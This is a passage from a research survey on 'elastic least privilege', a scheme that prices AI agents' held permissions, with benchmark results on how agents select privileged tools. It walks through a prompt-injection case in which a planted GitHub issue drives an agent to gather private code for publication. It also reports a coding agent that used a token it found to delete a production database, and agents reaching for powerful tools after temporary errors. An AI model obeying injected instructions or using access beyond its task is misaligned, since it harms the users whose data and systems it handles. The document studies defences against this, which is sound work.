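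The charge applies for as long as a tool stays on the list, so whoever pays the bill has a reason to remove tools. But it depends on the length of a tool's description, not on its power, and a tool that deletes a database may need only one line. In Anthropic's example, 35 GitHub tools took up about 26,000 tokens, or roughly 740 each, while 11 Slack tools took up about 21,000, or roughly 1,900 each. The average Slack tool therefore cost over two and a half times as much to keep as the average GitHub tool, even if the GitHub tool could change a company's code.

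The charge also applies to a tool's description, not to the permission to use the tool. To reduce the 55,000 tokens, Anthropic added a search tool that lets the model look up the other tools when it needs them. This cut the tokens used for definitions by about 85%, but the agent could still use every tool in the library. An organisation can therefore avoid most of the charge without removing any of the agent's permissions.

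## Elastic least privilege: a running cost on held authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for holding a permission, at a rate that depends on what the permission lets it do. Under this design, which they call elastic least privilege, an agent starts each task with very little authority. It can get more within limits its owner sets, but it pays for the extra authority as long as it holds it. The paper works through examples and leaves building and testing the design to later research.

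The argument for elastic least privilege is that systems such as Progent can already change an agent's permissions during a task, but rarely let the planner compare how much authority its options require or see what its current authority costs. Under elastic least privilege, the issuer would still enforce permissions, but the planner would see their prices and could choose a plan that needs less authority.

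### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

The owner sets the limits in advance. The baseline B is the set of permissions the agent always has, free of charge. The envelope V is the most it can hold without a change of policy. At any time t, the agent's held authority H(t) lies between the two:

B ⊆ H(t) ⊆ V.

The ceiling lists what the agent may never hold, whatever it pays.

In the paper's running example, a user has 48 private repositories, maintains a public repository, A, and contributes to another public repository, D. The agent's baseline lets it read issues in A and D. Its envelope lets it open pull requests and read or change the code in any of the 50 repositories. The ceiling rules out deletion, administrative changes and the three-part combination in Meta's Rule of Two.

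To apply that rule, the issuer labels permissions with three properties. Reading public issues carries U, for untrusted input, because any stranger can write one. Access to private code carries S, for sensitive data. Writing to a public repository carries X, for a channel to the outside. For each session, the issuer records the properties of every permission the agent has held, including those it has given back. If a request would bring the session's record to all three properties, the issuer refuses it before working out a price.

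The properties stay on record because an agent can still leak what it read before it returned the permission. The agent can't clear the record by opening a new session, since the issuer creates one only when an owner starts a task. Any sub-agents inherit the record. Parkinson and colleagues describe this method as an approximation to tracking the information itself. It assumes that the agent's context, memory and caches are wiped when the session ends, and it can't follow data that the agent has passed to an unrelated program.

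### How the price is set

Each permission x has a power w(x), the same weight as before (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering). The order follows rankings that platforms already use, such as GitHub's repository roles, which run from Read to Admin. The steep steps follow *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026), which describes a system that decides which tools an agent can see. That system gives medium-risk tools a penalty of 1 and high-risk tools a penalty of 4, so that one irreversible action adds a larger penalty than two reversible ones. It gives read-only tools no penalty, whereas elastic least privilege also charges for idle read access.

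The total power of the permissions held above the baseline is the agent's extension:

e(t) = Σ w(x).

The price also depends on how close the session is to the ceiling. If a forbidden combination has n properties and the session has k of them, the proximity is k/n. Where there are several such combinations, φ is the highest proximity among them. The issuer multiplies the price by

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

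Under the Rule of Two, a session with one of the three properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, but the issuer will already have refused the request. In the example, the baseline has property U, so the multiplier is never below 1.5.

Repeated requests add a surcharge. When the issuer makes a grant g at time t(g), it fixes a factor

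h(g) = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−(t(g) − t(j)) / T),

where the sum covers the times t(j) of all earlier requests, including refused ones. Here λ sets the size of the surcharge and T is its half-life. The example uses λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, so a request made a moment ago adds 25% to the price of the next one, and a request made half an hour ago adds 12.5%. An agent that keeps asking, whether because a tool is failing or because a planted instruction has put it in a loop, soon faces much higher prices. They fall again after it stops.

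Altogether, the agent pays at the rate

ρ(t) = s(t) × Σ h(g) · w(x(g)),

where the sum covers the grants it holds above the baseline and x(g) is the permission that grant g confers.

Because s multiplies the whole sum, a permission that takes the session closer to the ceiling also raises the price of everything the agent already holds. An attacker can't save anything by assembling a dangerous combination through small requests, because the price before surcharges depends only on what the agent holds and the session's properties, and surcharges make assembling it this way more expensive. This is Parkinson and colleagues' main reason for charging for held authority instead of for each access.

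The surcharge gives an agent some reason to keep a permission it will need again, but the effect is small at these settings. If an agent has two six-minute fixes separated by more than about 1.3 minutes, keeping its write access between them costs more than releasing it and asking again.

Parkinson and colleagues stress that administrators set the price as a signal of resistance, and that it does not estimate the probability of a compromise or the likely loss. Since power doesn't reflect confidentiality, a file's sensitivity affects the price only through the property S.

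### Leases and the refilling budget

The agent leases each extra permission for a period it requests, up to L / w(x). With L = 60 minutes, it can lease read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for less than seven. A full lease on any permission therefore comes to the same 60 units of authority-time.

The agent returns to its baseline when its leases expire or when the planner releases the extra permissions early. Early release stops the charge immediately. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline. Only early release depends on the agent's cooperation.

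The budget b works like the limits that let a network user send short bursts of traffic while capping the average. It refills at a steady rate r up to a capacity β. While it is neither empty nor full, it changes at the rate

db/dt = r − ρ(t).

The example budget has a capacity of 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. An agent with a full budget can therefore hold a small amount of standing access without reducing the budget, as long as it spends less than 5 units a minute in total. For instance, it could keep read access to A's code all day at about 1.5 units a minute, renewing the lease every hour, and still have 600 units left.

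Before granting a request, the issuer checks that the budget could support the new cost rate for a set time (ten minutes in the example) without a refill. If the budget is too small but the request is within the envelope and the ceiling, the issuer refers the request to the owner. If the owner approves, the agent gets a top-up equal to the cost of the approved permissions over their leases. The agent can spend the top-up only on those permissions, in the same session and task, and any remainder expires with the leases. Sub-agents draw on their parent's budget, so an agent can't get a larger budget by starting them.

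The owner can also change the baseline over time. An audit suggests adding permissions that the agent leases in task after task and removing baseline permissions that go unused. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission for its work but doesn't show that it is safe to hold all the time. A larger baseline can also restrict the agent. If the owner added write access to A, every session would start with both U and X, and the ceiling would block all access to private code.

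### A bound on authority-time

The budget limits how much authority-time an agent can accumulate above its baseline. Between times t₀ and t₁, the agent can spend at most what was in the budget at the start, plus the refill, plus any top-ups, written Δ:

∫ρ(t) dt ≤ b(t₀) + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ.

The multiplier s and the surcharge factor h are never below 1, so the cost rate is always at least as high as the extension. One unit of budget therefore buys at most one unit of authority-time, and

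∫e(t) dt ≤ b(t₀) + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ.

If an hour starts with a full budget and has no top-ups, the bound is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, equivalent to reading 15 extra repositories for the whole hour. In practice, the multiplier lowers this limit. With a multiplier of at least 1.5, the agent in the example can accumulate at most 600 units in the hour, or at most 300 if the session has two of the three properties throughout.

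The programmer's broad token, which allows reading and writing in 50 repositories, accumulates 50 × (1 + 3) × 60 = 12,000 units in an hour. The elastic scheme's upper bound is 1,020, including 120 for the two baseline permissions. A token that can only read and write in A accumulates 240. The scheme therefore keeps authority well below that of a broad allowlist, but not necessarily below that of a list that fits the task. Each top-up also raises the bound, so an owner who approves every request without reading it weakens the scheme's protection.

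Salim and colleagues earlier offered a similar guarantee for hospital staff, whose potential for misuse was "always bounded by their allocated budget". Parkinson and colleagues restate this bound for authority held over time, and acknowledge that any metered budget would provide it. The multiplier, the surcharge and the visible prices affect how much authority the budget buys and show the planner what it is paying for, but they add no further guarantee.

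### Fixing a build

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with two main cases from a short simulation. They chose the settings to make the model's behaviour easy to see, and neither case is an experiment. In the first case, they also assumed that the planner would respond sensibly to prices.

At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. The session has one property, so read access to A's code would cost 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds a second property and doubles the multiplier. The planner leases only read access and finds the fault in six minutes, which costs 9 units.

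At minute 46, the agent asks for write access. Its earlier request was six minutes ago, so the surcharge factor for writing is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22. The total rate becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent pushes the fix and releases both permissions at minute 52. The charge for the second six minutes is about 84 units, which brings the total to about 93.

If the agent had instead asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have paid 12 × 20 = 240 units. The paper compares only these two plans. The table also includes a third, in which the agent asks for both permissions at once but releases them when the work is done.

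| Plan | Budget units charged | Authority-time above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lease both for 20 minutes and keep them | 240 | 80 |
| Lease both and release them after 12 minutes | 144 | 48 |
| Read for six minutes, add writing for six, then release both | 93 | 30 |

Nearly two-thirds of the saving comes from releasing the permissions early, and the rest from waiting to request write access. A fixed 12-minute lease would have achieved the larger part without charging for permissions, but only if someone had known in advance how long the job would take.

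The budget would also have covered the most wasteful plan. That plan would have left 460 of the 600 units after the refill, compared with about 546 for the careful plan. There was no realistic risk of running out, so the planner would have economised only if it responded to the prices themselves.

### An agent under attack

The second case is modelled on the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated against GitHub's server. At minute 90, in a new session, the user asks for a summary of the issues in D. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92, the agent requests read access to one more private repository each minute. The table shows the budget over time, calculated with the paper's formulas.

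| Minute | What happens | Cost per minute afterwards | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | The agent gets read access to its first private repository | 3.5 | 600 |
| 96 | It gets a fifth, but the issuer refuses its request to open a pull request on D | 24.5 | 577 |
| 99 | It gets an eighth | 49.3 | 494 |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth, and the issuer refers the request to the owner | 49.3 | 450 |
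| 110 | The budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight | 0 | 0 |
| 125 | The issuer refuses a second pull request | 0 | 74 |
| 130 | The request to the owner expires unanswered | 0 | 99 |

Private code adds S to the session, so the multiplier is 3 from the first grant. The surcharge factor rises from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth. A ninth would have raised the cost to about 59 units a minute. The issuer requires enough units for ten minutes, or about 590, but only 450 are left.

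The issuer adds the next 21 requests to the ninth, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories when the agent should be writing an issue summary. Parkinson and colleagues would have the issuer write the explanation from its own records, because an attacker may control the reasons the agent gives.

The ceiling stopped the leak. When the agent first tried to publish, it still had 577 units, enough to pay for the permission. The issuer refused because the session already had U and S, and a pull request would have added X. It refused again at minute 125 for the same reason, although by then the agent had lost its access to all eight repositories.

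The budget only limited the agent's access to private code. The agent could still hold eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, long enough to copy a lot of code. Most of this limit came from the multiplier and the surcharge. If each read had been charged only its power of 1, the same budget would have covered all 30 repositories the agent asked for and lasted until about minute 133. The agent would have accumulated 795 units of authority-time instead of about 117. The two adjustments don't add a guarantee, but they can greatly reduce the authority an agent accumulates in a burst like this one.

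The outcome also depended on the labels. In this example, only writes to public repositories carry X, so the agent could have paid for write access to a private repository and damaged the code in it. Labelling private writes with X as well would prevent this, but the agent could then never fix a build in a private repository, because every session already carries U and private code carries S.

Even with the original labels, the ceiling blocks some legitimate work. A user might want to move code from a private repository to a public one, and the issuer would refuse. A fresh session wouldn't help if the agent acquired the same properties again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve that particular use, or that a trusted process prepare a cleaned copy for a separate session to publish. Properties that stay on record also keep prices up. If the agent that fixed the build later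 needed to read A's code again in the same session, it would pay 3 units a minute instead of 1.5, plus any surcharge.

### What the planner sees

The issuer calculates the prices and the tool interface shows them to the planner. For each tool, the planner sees how much its cost rate would rise, given the permissions it already holds. In the build-fix task, this let it compare 1.5 units a minute for reading with 12 for reading and writing before it asked for either. It also sees the cost of permissions it holds but isn't using, and can release them. If the issuer refuses a request, it returns the reason, which is the ceiling, the envelope or the budget, and suggests a cheaper alternative if there is one.

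Parkinson and colleagues argue that a sensible planner should then release permissions it no longer needs, because exhausting its budget would stop its task. This incentive is strongest when the budget is nearly empty. The build-fix agent always had more than 500 units left, so it was in no danger of being stopped.

The paper's central hypothesis is that planners respond to the prices, but they might instead ignore them or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues concluded from a companion experiment, in which nothing was enforced, that showing privilege to the planner can complement enforcement but can't replace it. Visible prices can also reveal to an agent under an attacker's control which repositories are sensitive, so one option in the proposal is to show broad price bands instead of exact figures.

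The guarantees hold even if the planner doesn't use the prices, because the issuer applies the ceiling, ends the leases and runs the budget.

### Every route through the issuer

The guarantees hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, including the credentials its tools hold. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding of their four assumptions. The issuer can measure only the authority it has granted, but an agent may find more elsewhere, for example in a token stored inside a tool or through another program that will act on its behalf.

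For example, in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database at Railway, a hosting service. According to Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but its API carried it out immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

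Elastic least privilege would not have prevented this deletion if the token had stayed on the machine. The agent didn't need to ask the issuer for anything, so the issuer would have recorded no request, charged nothing and been unable to apply the ceiling. Preventing the deletion would have required removing the token or making Railway reject requests that didn't come through the issuer.

The second assumption, that the baseline satisfies the ceiling, is easier to check. The third, that the labels are correct, is harder to check because most tools are described in ordinary language. If someone labels a tool as having no outside channel when it has one, the issuer may allow the combination that the ceiling is meant to forbid. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose labels and other software could check them against the tool's declared scopes and, where available,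 its code.

The fourth assumption is that credentials expire with their leases and that the issuer can withdraw them quickly. Existing systems provide some of this. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that is limited to named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. For a 20-minute write lease, the issuer would have to revoke the token early or route the agent's calls through a proxy it controls. Revocation takes time to reach every system, and requests already under way still complete, so the agent can exceed its bound during the delay. If withdrawing eight reads took a minute, the agent would gain 8 extra units of authority-time.

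### Exposure and harm

Even when all four assumptions hold, the bound limits an agent's exposure, not the harm it does. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the Railway deletion took nine seconds. Holding a permission with the highest power, 9, for nine seconds uses 1.35 units of authority-time, and the example's budget allows up to 900 in an hour. No budget large enough for ordinary work would rule out an action that brief. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that permissions whose misuse can't be undone be restricted by the ceiling or require approval for each use. In their running example, the ceiling forbids deletion.

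Another approach, described in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), is to charge each action according to the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery, and to deny an action that would take the total over a shared limit. In one simulation, 50 purchasing agents each kept to their own spending cap, but they all reacted to the same alert about a supplier's prices. Without a shared budget, their combined exposure exceeded the company's risk limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, it stayed within the limit in every run. This kind of budget can stop a single very damaging action if the charge is set correctly, but it gives an agent no reason to return permissions it isn't using. A system could use both kinds of budget, since they limit different things.

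Parkinson and colleagues also concede that the absolute prices are arbitrary. The bound holds for any positive weights, so it doesn't help in choosing them. If the budget is too small, the agent must keep asking its owner, and an attacker can use up the budget to block legitimate work. If it is too large, the prices have little effect.

The 600-unit capacity in the example seems larger than necessary. A capacity of 150 units, with the same refill, would still have covered the build fix and would have limited the injected agent to three private repositories instead of eight. But an honest task that needed four private repositories in quick succession would then have needed the owner's approval too. The paper proposes choosing the settings by replaying recorded tasks and attacks to find values at which ordinary work rarely needs the owner's approval and attacks run out of budget early. Researchers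 would first need a shared collection of such recordings, labelled with the permissions each step required.

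## Whether agents respond to a visible cost

A holding cost adds something beyond leases and ceilings only if the planner reads the price and acts on it. No published experiment appears to have charged an agent for the permissions it holds. The closest evidence is about which tools agents choose and whether information about a tool's power changes that choice.

### How often agents over-reach

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures over-privileged selection. It has 544 scenarios from fields such as databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario, including the task of changing an employee's manager, offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six is enough. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second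 call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns.

Yang and colleagues counted a scenario against the agent if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The errors were temporary and had nothing to do with permissions, so retrying would have worked.

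Training models to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce over-privileged selection. AgentAlign training cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged selection only fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, because the tasks in ToolPrivBench are harmless and the agent is allowed to use all six tools. Training aimed directly at privilege lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, although the training scenarios had the same pattern of errors as the test.

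*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on agent skills. A skill is written instructions for one type of task, with notes on its scope and the tools it involves. In one test, the model had to search a library of 20 skills and pick the least powerful one that could handle a request. In the other, it received the right skill and had to choose the tools. The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of the tool choices.

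In the tool test, a model failed if it chose any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a weak one. Empty and unreadable answers also counted as failures, and these made up 22.8% of GPT-5.4's answers. Even excluding such answers, the models chose a tool outside that set in 43.8–61.2% of cases.

The models failed on 3.3–16.7% of skill choices when it was fairly clear how much authority a request needed, but on 75.3–87.3% when the wording suggested a broader scope than necessary. They also failed on 75.0–97.8% of tool choices when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, such as the name of a folder.

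Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-reached in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench's scenarios but failed on 56.8% of the tool choices in FORTIS, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Neither benchmark shows the model the tools' privilege levels. A model that picks the stronger tool might disregard privilege, or might fail to identify which tool is stronger. A visible price could help much more in the second case.

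### Adding a cost to each tool's description

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents respond to a visible cost in October 2026, in the companion experiment to their proposal. They ran all of ToolPrivBench on eight models, with a note added to the end of each tool's description. In the manager task, one ordinary tool had the note "Privilege: write, cost 3/10", and the tool that writes directly to the database had "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". A sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, explained the scale. The models were not told to keep the cost down, and choosing a high-cost tool had no consequences.

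For the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted labels for 3,264 tools from their names and descriptions, without being told which ones the benchmark classed as powerful. An independent rater then labelled a sample of 150 tools. The rater chose the same class as Claude (read, write or administer) for 82% of them and a cost within two points of Claude's for 88%.

Each model worked through the scenarios under five conditions:

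- no addition
- the cost notes
- an instruction to follow least privilege, and to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level before escalating
- both the notes and the instruction
- irrelevant notes in the same format, giving each tool's typical response time

Including some smaller tests, there were 27,456 runs. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. "Premature" means the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try, and "delayed" means it tried all three ordinary tools first. A "safe" completion used no powerful tool.

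| What the planner received | Premature | Delayed | Safe completion | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Cost notes | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |
| Irrelevant notes | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |

The cost notes alone halved premature selection, from 38.4% to 19.1%. The instruction alone reduced it to 9.9%, and the two together to 2.9%. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once, with one order of tools, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction from the notes alone is 15.6 to 23.2 percentage points.

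### Escalating later instead of not at all

The cost notes look much less useful when judged by safe completion, which rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. A rise in delayed selection offset most of the fall in premature selection.

In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without the cost notes or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With only the cost notes, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and the retry worked. The notes alone helped little here, because a mistake with the powerful tool can do as much damage on the fourth call as on the second.

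The instruction's advantage may come partly from its advice to retry, which the notes lack, since these scenarios rewarded retrying. A condition with only the retry advice would have shown how much of the improvement came from a preference for less authority.

The other seven models mostly followed the same pattern.

| Model | Premature: no addition | Premature: costs | Premature: both | Safe: no addition | Safe: costs | Safe: both |
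|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

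The notes lowered premature selection on every model, though Claude's rate was already so low that its change could be chance. Kimi K2.5 showed the clearest real avoidance, with safe completion rising from 5.5% to 14.2%. DeepSeek-v3.2's premature selection also fell, but the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%, at least partly because it less often gave up without calling any tool.

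Adding the notes to the instruction did not always help either. With the instruction alone, GPT-5.2 completed 68.9% of scenarios safely and Claude 30.0%, and both completed fewer safely when they also had the notes. Five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of scenarios safely even in their best condition.

Parkinson and colleagues also ran the scenarios on the smaller models with tools that worked the first time. Without notes or an instruction, Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%, so most of their over-reaching was a reaction to errors. For these two models, making the ordinary tools more reliable would reduce over-reaching more than labelling the powerful tools would.

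### Irrelevant notes and wrong costs

The condition with response times was meant to test whether any extra text would have had the same effect. Small changes to a tool's description can strongly affect which tool an agent picks. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that adding a lot of praise, such as "world-class", made two models choose the praised tool about 43 percentage points more often. A tool's position in the list also affects the choice, so Parkinson and colleagues listed the tools in the same shuffled order in every condition.

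The irrelevant notes did not measurably reduce premature selection on any model. On DeepSeek they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%, and on Qwen3-8B from 56.6% to 62.3%. The cost notes therefore reduced premature selection because of their information about privilege. But DeepSeek's result also shows that adding harmless text to tool descriptions can make an agent over-reach more.

In a smaller test on 100 scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. Premature selection by Qwen3-8B fell from 53% without notes to 40% with correct costs and 38% with partly wrong ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 55%, 39% and 44%. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test can't show whether the random numbers made any difference, but the notes still seemed to reduce premature selection.

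The wrong costs also appeared next to correct classes, and Qwen3-8B did just as well with the class alone, so it may not have needed the numbers. The larger model is a better test because the class alone had no effect on it. Both models responded at least as well to three bands (low, medium and high) as to exact costs, which is encouraging for the proposal's option of showing price bands.

Random errors in the labels are also easier to cope with than deliberate ones. If a model follows the labels even when some are wrong, someone who can edit them could make a dangerous tool look cheap. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that the labels must come from a source that nothing in the planner's input can change. Mohammadi proposes a similar safeguard for risk budgets, in which a trusted registry identifies each action and charges anything it can't identify at the highest matching rate. In the experiment's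 main conditions, the costs separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly in every scenario, but labels in real use would probably be less accurate.

### When less authority means less work

A test of visible costs has to count completed tasks as well as premature selections. With the cost notes, Llama-3.1-8B's premature selection fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its completion rate also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%.

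Llama completed fewer scenarios with the notes because, after its first error, it often called a tool that did not exist, which ended the run. It did this in 96 of the 544 scenarios without notes and in 296 with them. The irrelevant notes had a similar but weaker effect, with 173 such calls and a completion rate of 67.8%, so part of the drop came from having more text in the descriptions. Llama is a small, old model by current standards, and information alone reduced completion little or not at all on the other models. Completion fell by about five points on Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 and rose by ten on DeepSeek.

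Claude Sonnet 4.6 also left most tasks unfinished, but for a more sensible reason. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and stopped to report the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This counts as a failure in the experiment, but many owners would prefer it to an agent that overwrites the employee database because a website was down for maintenance.

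An issuer that measured only authority couldn't distinguish an agent that breaks down from one that stops to ask for help. Both save budget under a holding cost, so the budget balance can't show whether the price is working.

### Talk of rewards and actual resources

The cost notes had no consequences, so the models may have used them as information about the tools rather than as an incentive. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested a more direct appeal to incentives by giving agents 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a common meeting time or combining figures from a table. Some prompts were neutral, while others told the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success.

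Su also varied the resources. In the basic arrangement, a small DeepSeek model had one attempt at each task. In the other, the more valuable tasks were given to a stronger Kimi model that was allowed more reasoning, and any task that failed an outside check got a second attempt with feedback. Each of the four combinations covered all 60 tasks, for 240 runs in total.

Mentioning bonuses made no detectable difference. With basic resources, success was 90.0% under the neutral prompt and 86.7% under the persuasive one, a gap of about two tasks that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Under the neutral prompt, the additional resources raised success from 90.0% to 100% (p = 0.032) but cost 4.8 times as much.

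Su presents this as a contrast between words and real allocation, but it is weak evidence that agents respond to real incentives. Su's software assigned the stronger model to valuable tasks, so the agents neither earned it nor risked losing it, and a stronger model with a second attempt would be expected to do better anyway. The test also had little room to detect an effect of either kind. The whole improvement came from 15 scheduling tasks, because the agents did so well on the others that they could not improve.

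Su's theory is more useful here than the result. It holds that an incentive can change an agent's behaviour only through what the agent can do, what it receives or what it believes. A promised bonus gives the agent no information about how to schedule a meeting, but a cost note shows that one tool has administrative power and another doesn't. An agent that already has some preference for caution can use that information straight away. This could explain why the cost note worked and the promised bonus didn't. It would also mean that the visible price in elastic least privilege works mainly as a label, and that the threat of an empty budget adds little until the issuer withdraws permissions.

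### Agents that can see a budget

Agents respond when they can see how much of a real budget is left, though not always by using less of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. They limited the number of searches and page visits and stopped each agent when it reached either limit. After each tool call, some agents received a short message showing how many calls they had used and how many remained.

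The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Limit on each tool | Budget shown | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages opened per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | no | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 calls | yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |
| 100 calls | no | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |

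Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with a visible budget of 10 calls matched one with a hidden budget of 100 while costing 31% less. But it made more calls and cost about 31% more than an agent with the same limit of 10 that couldn't see its budget. In doing so, it followed the budget message, which ended by asking it to make the best use of its resources.

That is a good result for a search budget, where unused calls are wasted, but a privilege budget has the opposite purpose. If a planner treats 600 units of privilege budget as an allowance to use well, it may hold more authority than if it had never seen the number. The wording around a budget could matter as much as the budget itself. *Budget-Aware Tool Use* at least shows that models from 2025 could take a running balance into account without extra training.

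Models also differ in how they respond to prices. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that make bookings, reports that 21 models were less likely to choose an option as its price rose, while price had no effect on two small ones. About half of the 21 responded to differences in dollars, so a $50 discount had the same effect on a $100 booking as on an $800 one. The rest responded to proportions. If models respond to charges for authority in the same way, the weights of 1, 3 and 9 for reading, writing and administering would affect them differently. A model that responds to differences would treat the step from writing to administering (6) as three times the step from reading to writing (2), while one that responds to proportions would treat them as equal, because each step triples the weight.

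In both PriceBench and the search experiment, the agent pays for what it buys or uses. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives agents a price for each call and a fixed budget in money. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, come closer to pricing access, because their costs apply to every tool an agent receives, even if the task doesn't require it. They score a set of tools A by

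payoff = v − λ Σ c(j),

where v is 1 if A includes every tool the task needs and 0 if it doesn't, c(j) is the cost of tool j, and λ sets how heavily costs count. With λ = 0.12 and a cost of 1 for each tool, a sufficient set of seven tools scores 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, and a sufficient set of four scores 0.52. Leaving out one necessary tool makes the score negative.

Feng and colleagues trained a small program to decide how many tools to give an agent. In customer-service tasks for an online shop, it cut the number of read-only tools from 7 to 4.4 on average, with about the same success. This supports the idea that a cost on access can remove unnecessary tools without much harm. But the planner was not shown the costs. The program made the choice before the task began, and the planner could not add or return tools. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that even leading models do not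 reliably follow the lowest-cost plan when tasks become more complex or tool costs change, as they would throughout a task under elastic least privilege.

### From a label to a running charge

In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, all six tools stayed available throughout. The agent's held authority was therefore the same in every condition, and only its exercised authority changed. An attacker who took over the best-scoring agent would have had the same three powerful tools as an attacker who took over the worst-scoring one.

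The cost notes also appeared when they were easiest to use, while the planner was comparing tools and could see the lower-cost alternative in the same list. The build-fix agent makes a similar choice when it decides what to request, so the experiment gives some reason to expect a better first choice there. Returning access is different because the planner has to remember a permission it has stopped using, judge whether it will need it again, and use a step to give it back. No model in these tests had the option to return access.

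Several newer models have not been tested even with simple cost notes. The eight models tested did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which both appear in FORTIS, or the later DeepSeek and Kimi models in Su's test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the labels but was not tested. Newer models may need the notes less, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely over-reached without them, but Li and colleagues found no steady improvement with capability. In their skill test, GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It also failed more often in their tool test, but only because of its empty and unreadable answers. It chose too much authority less often there than GPT-5.4-mini did (43.8% against 58.8%).

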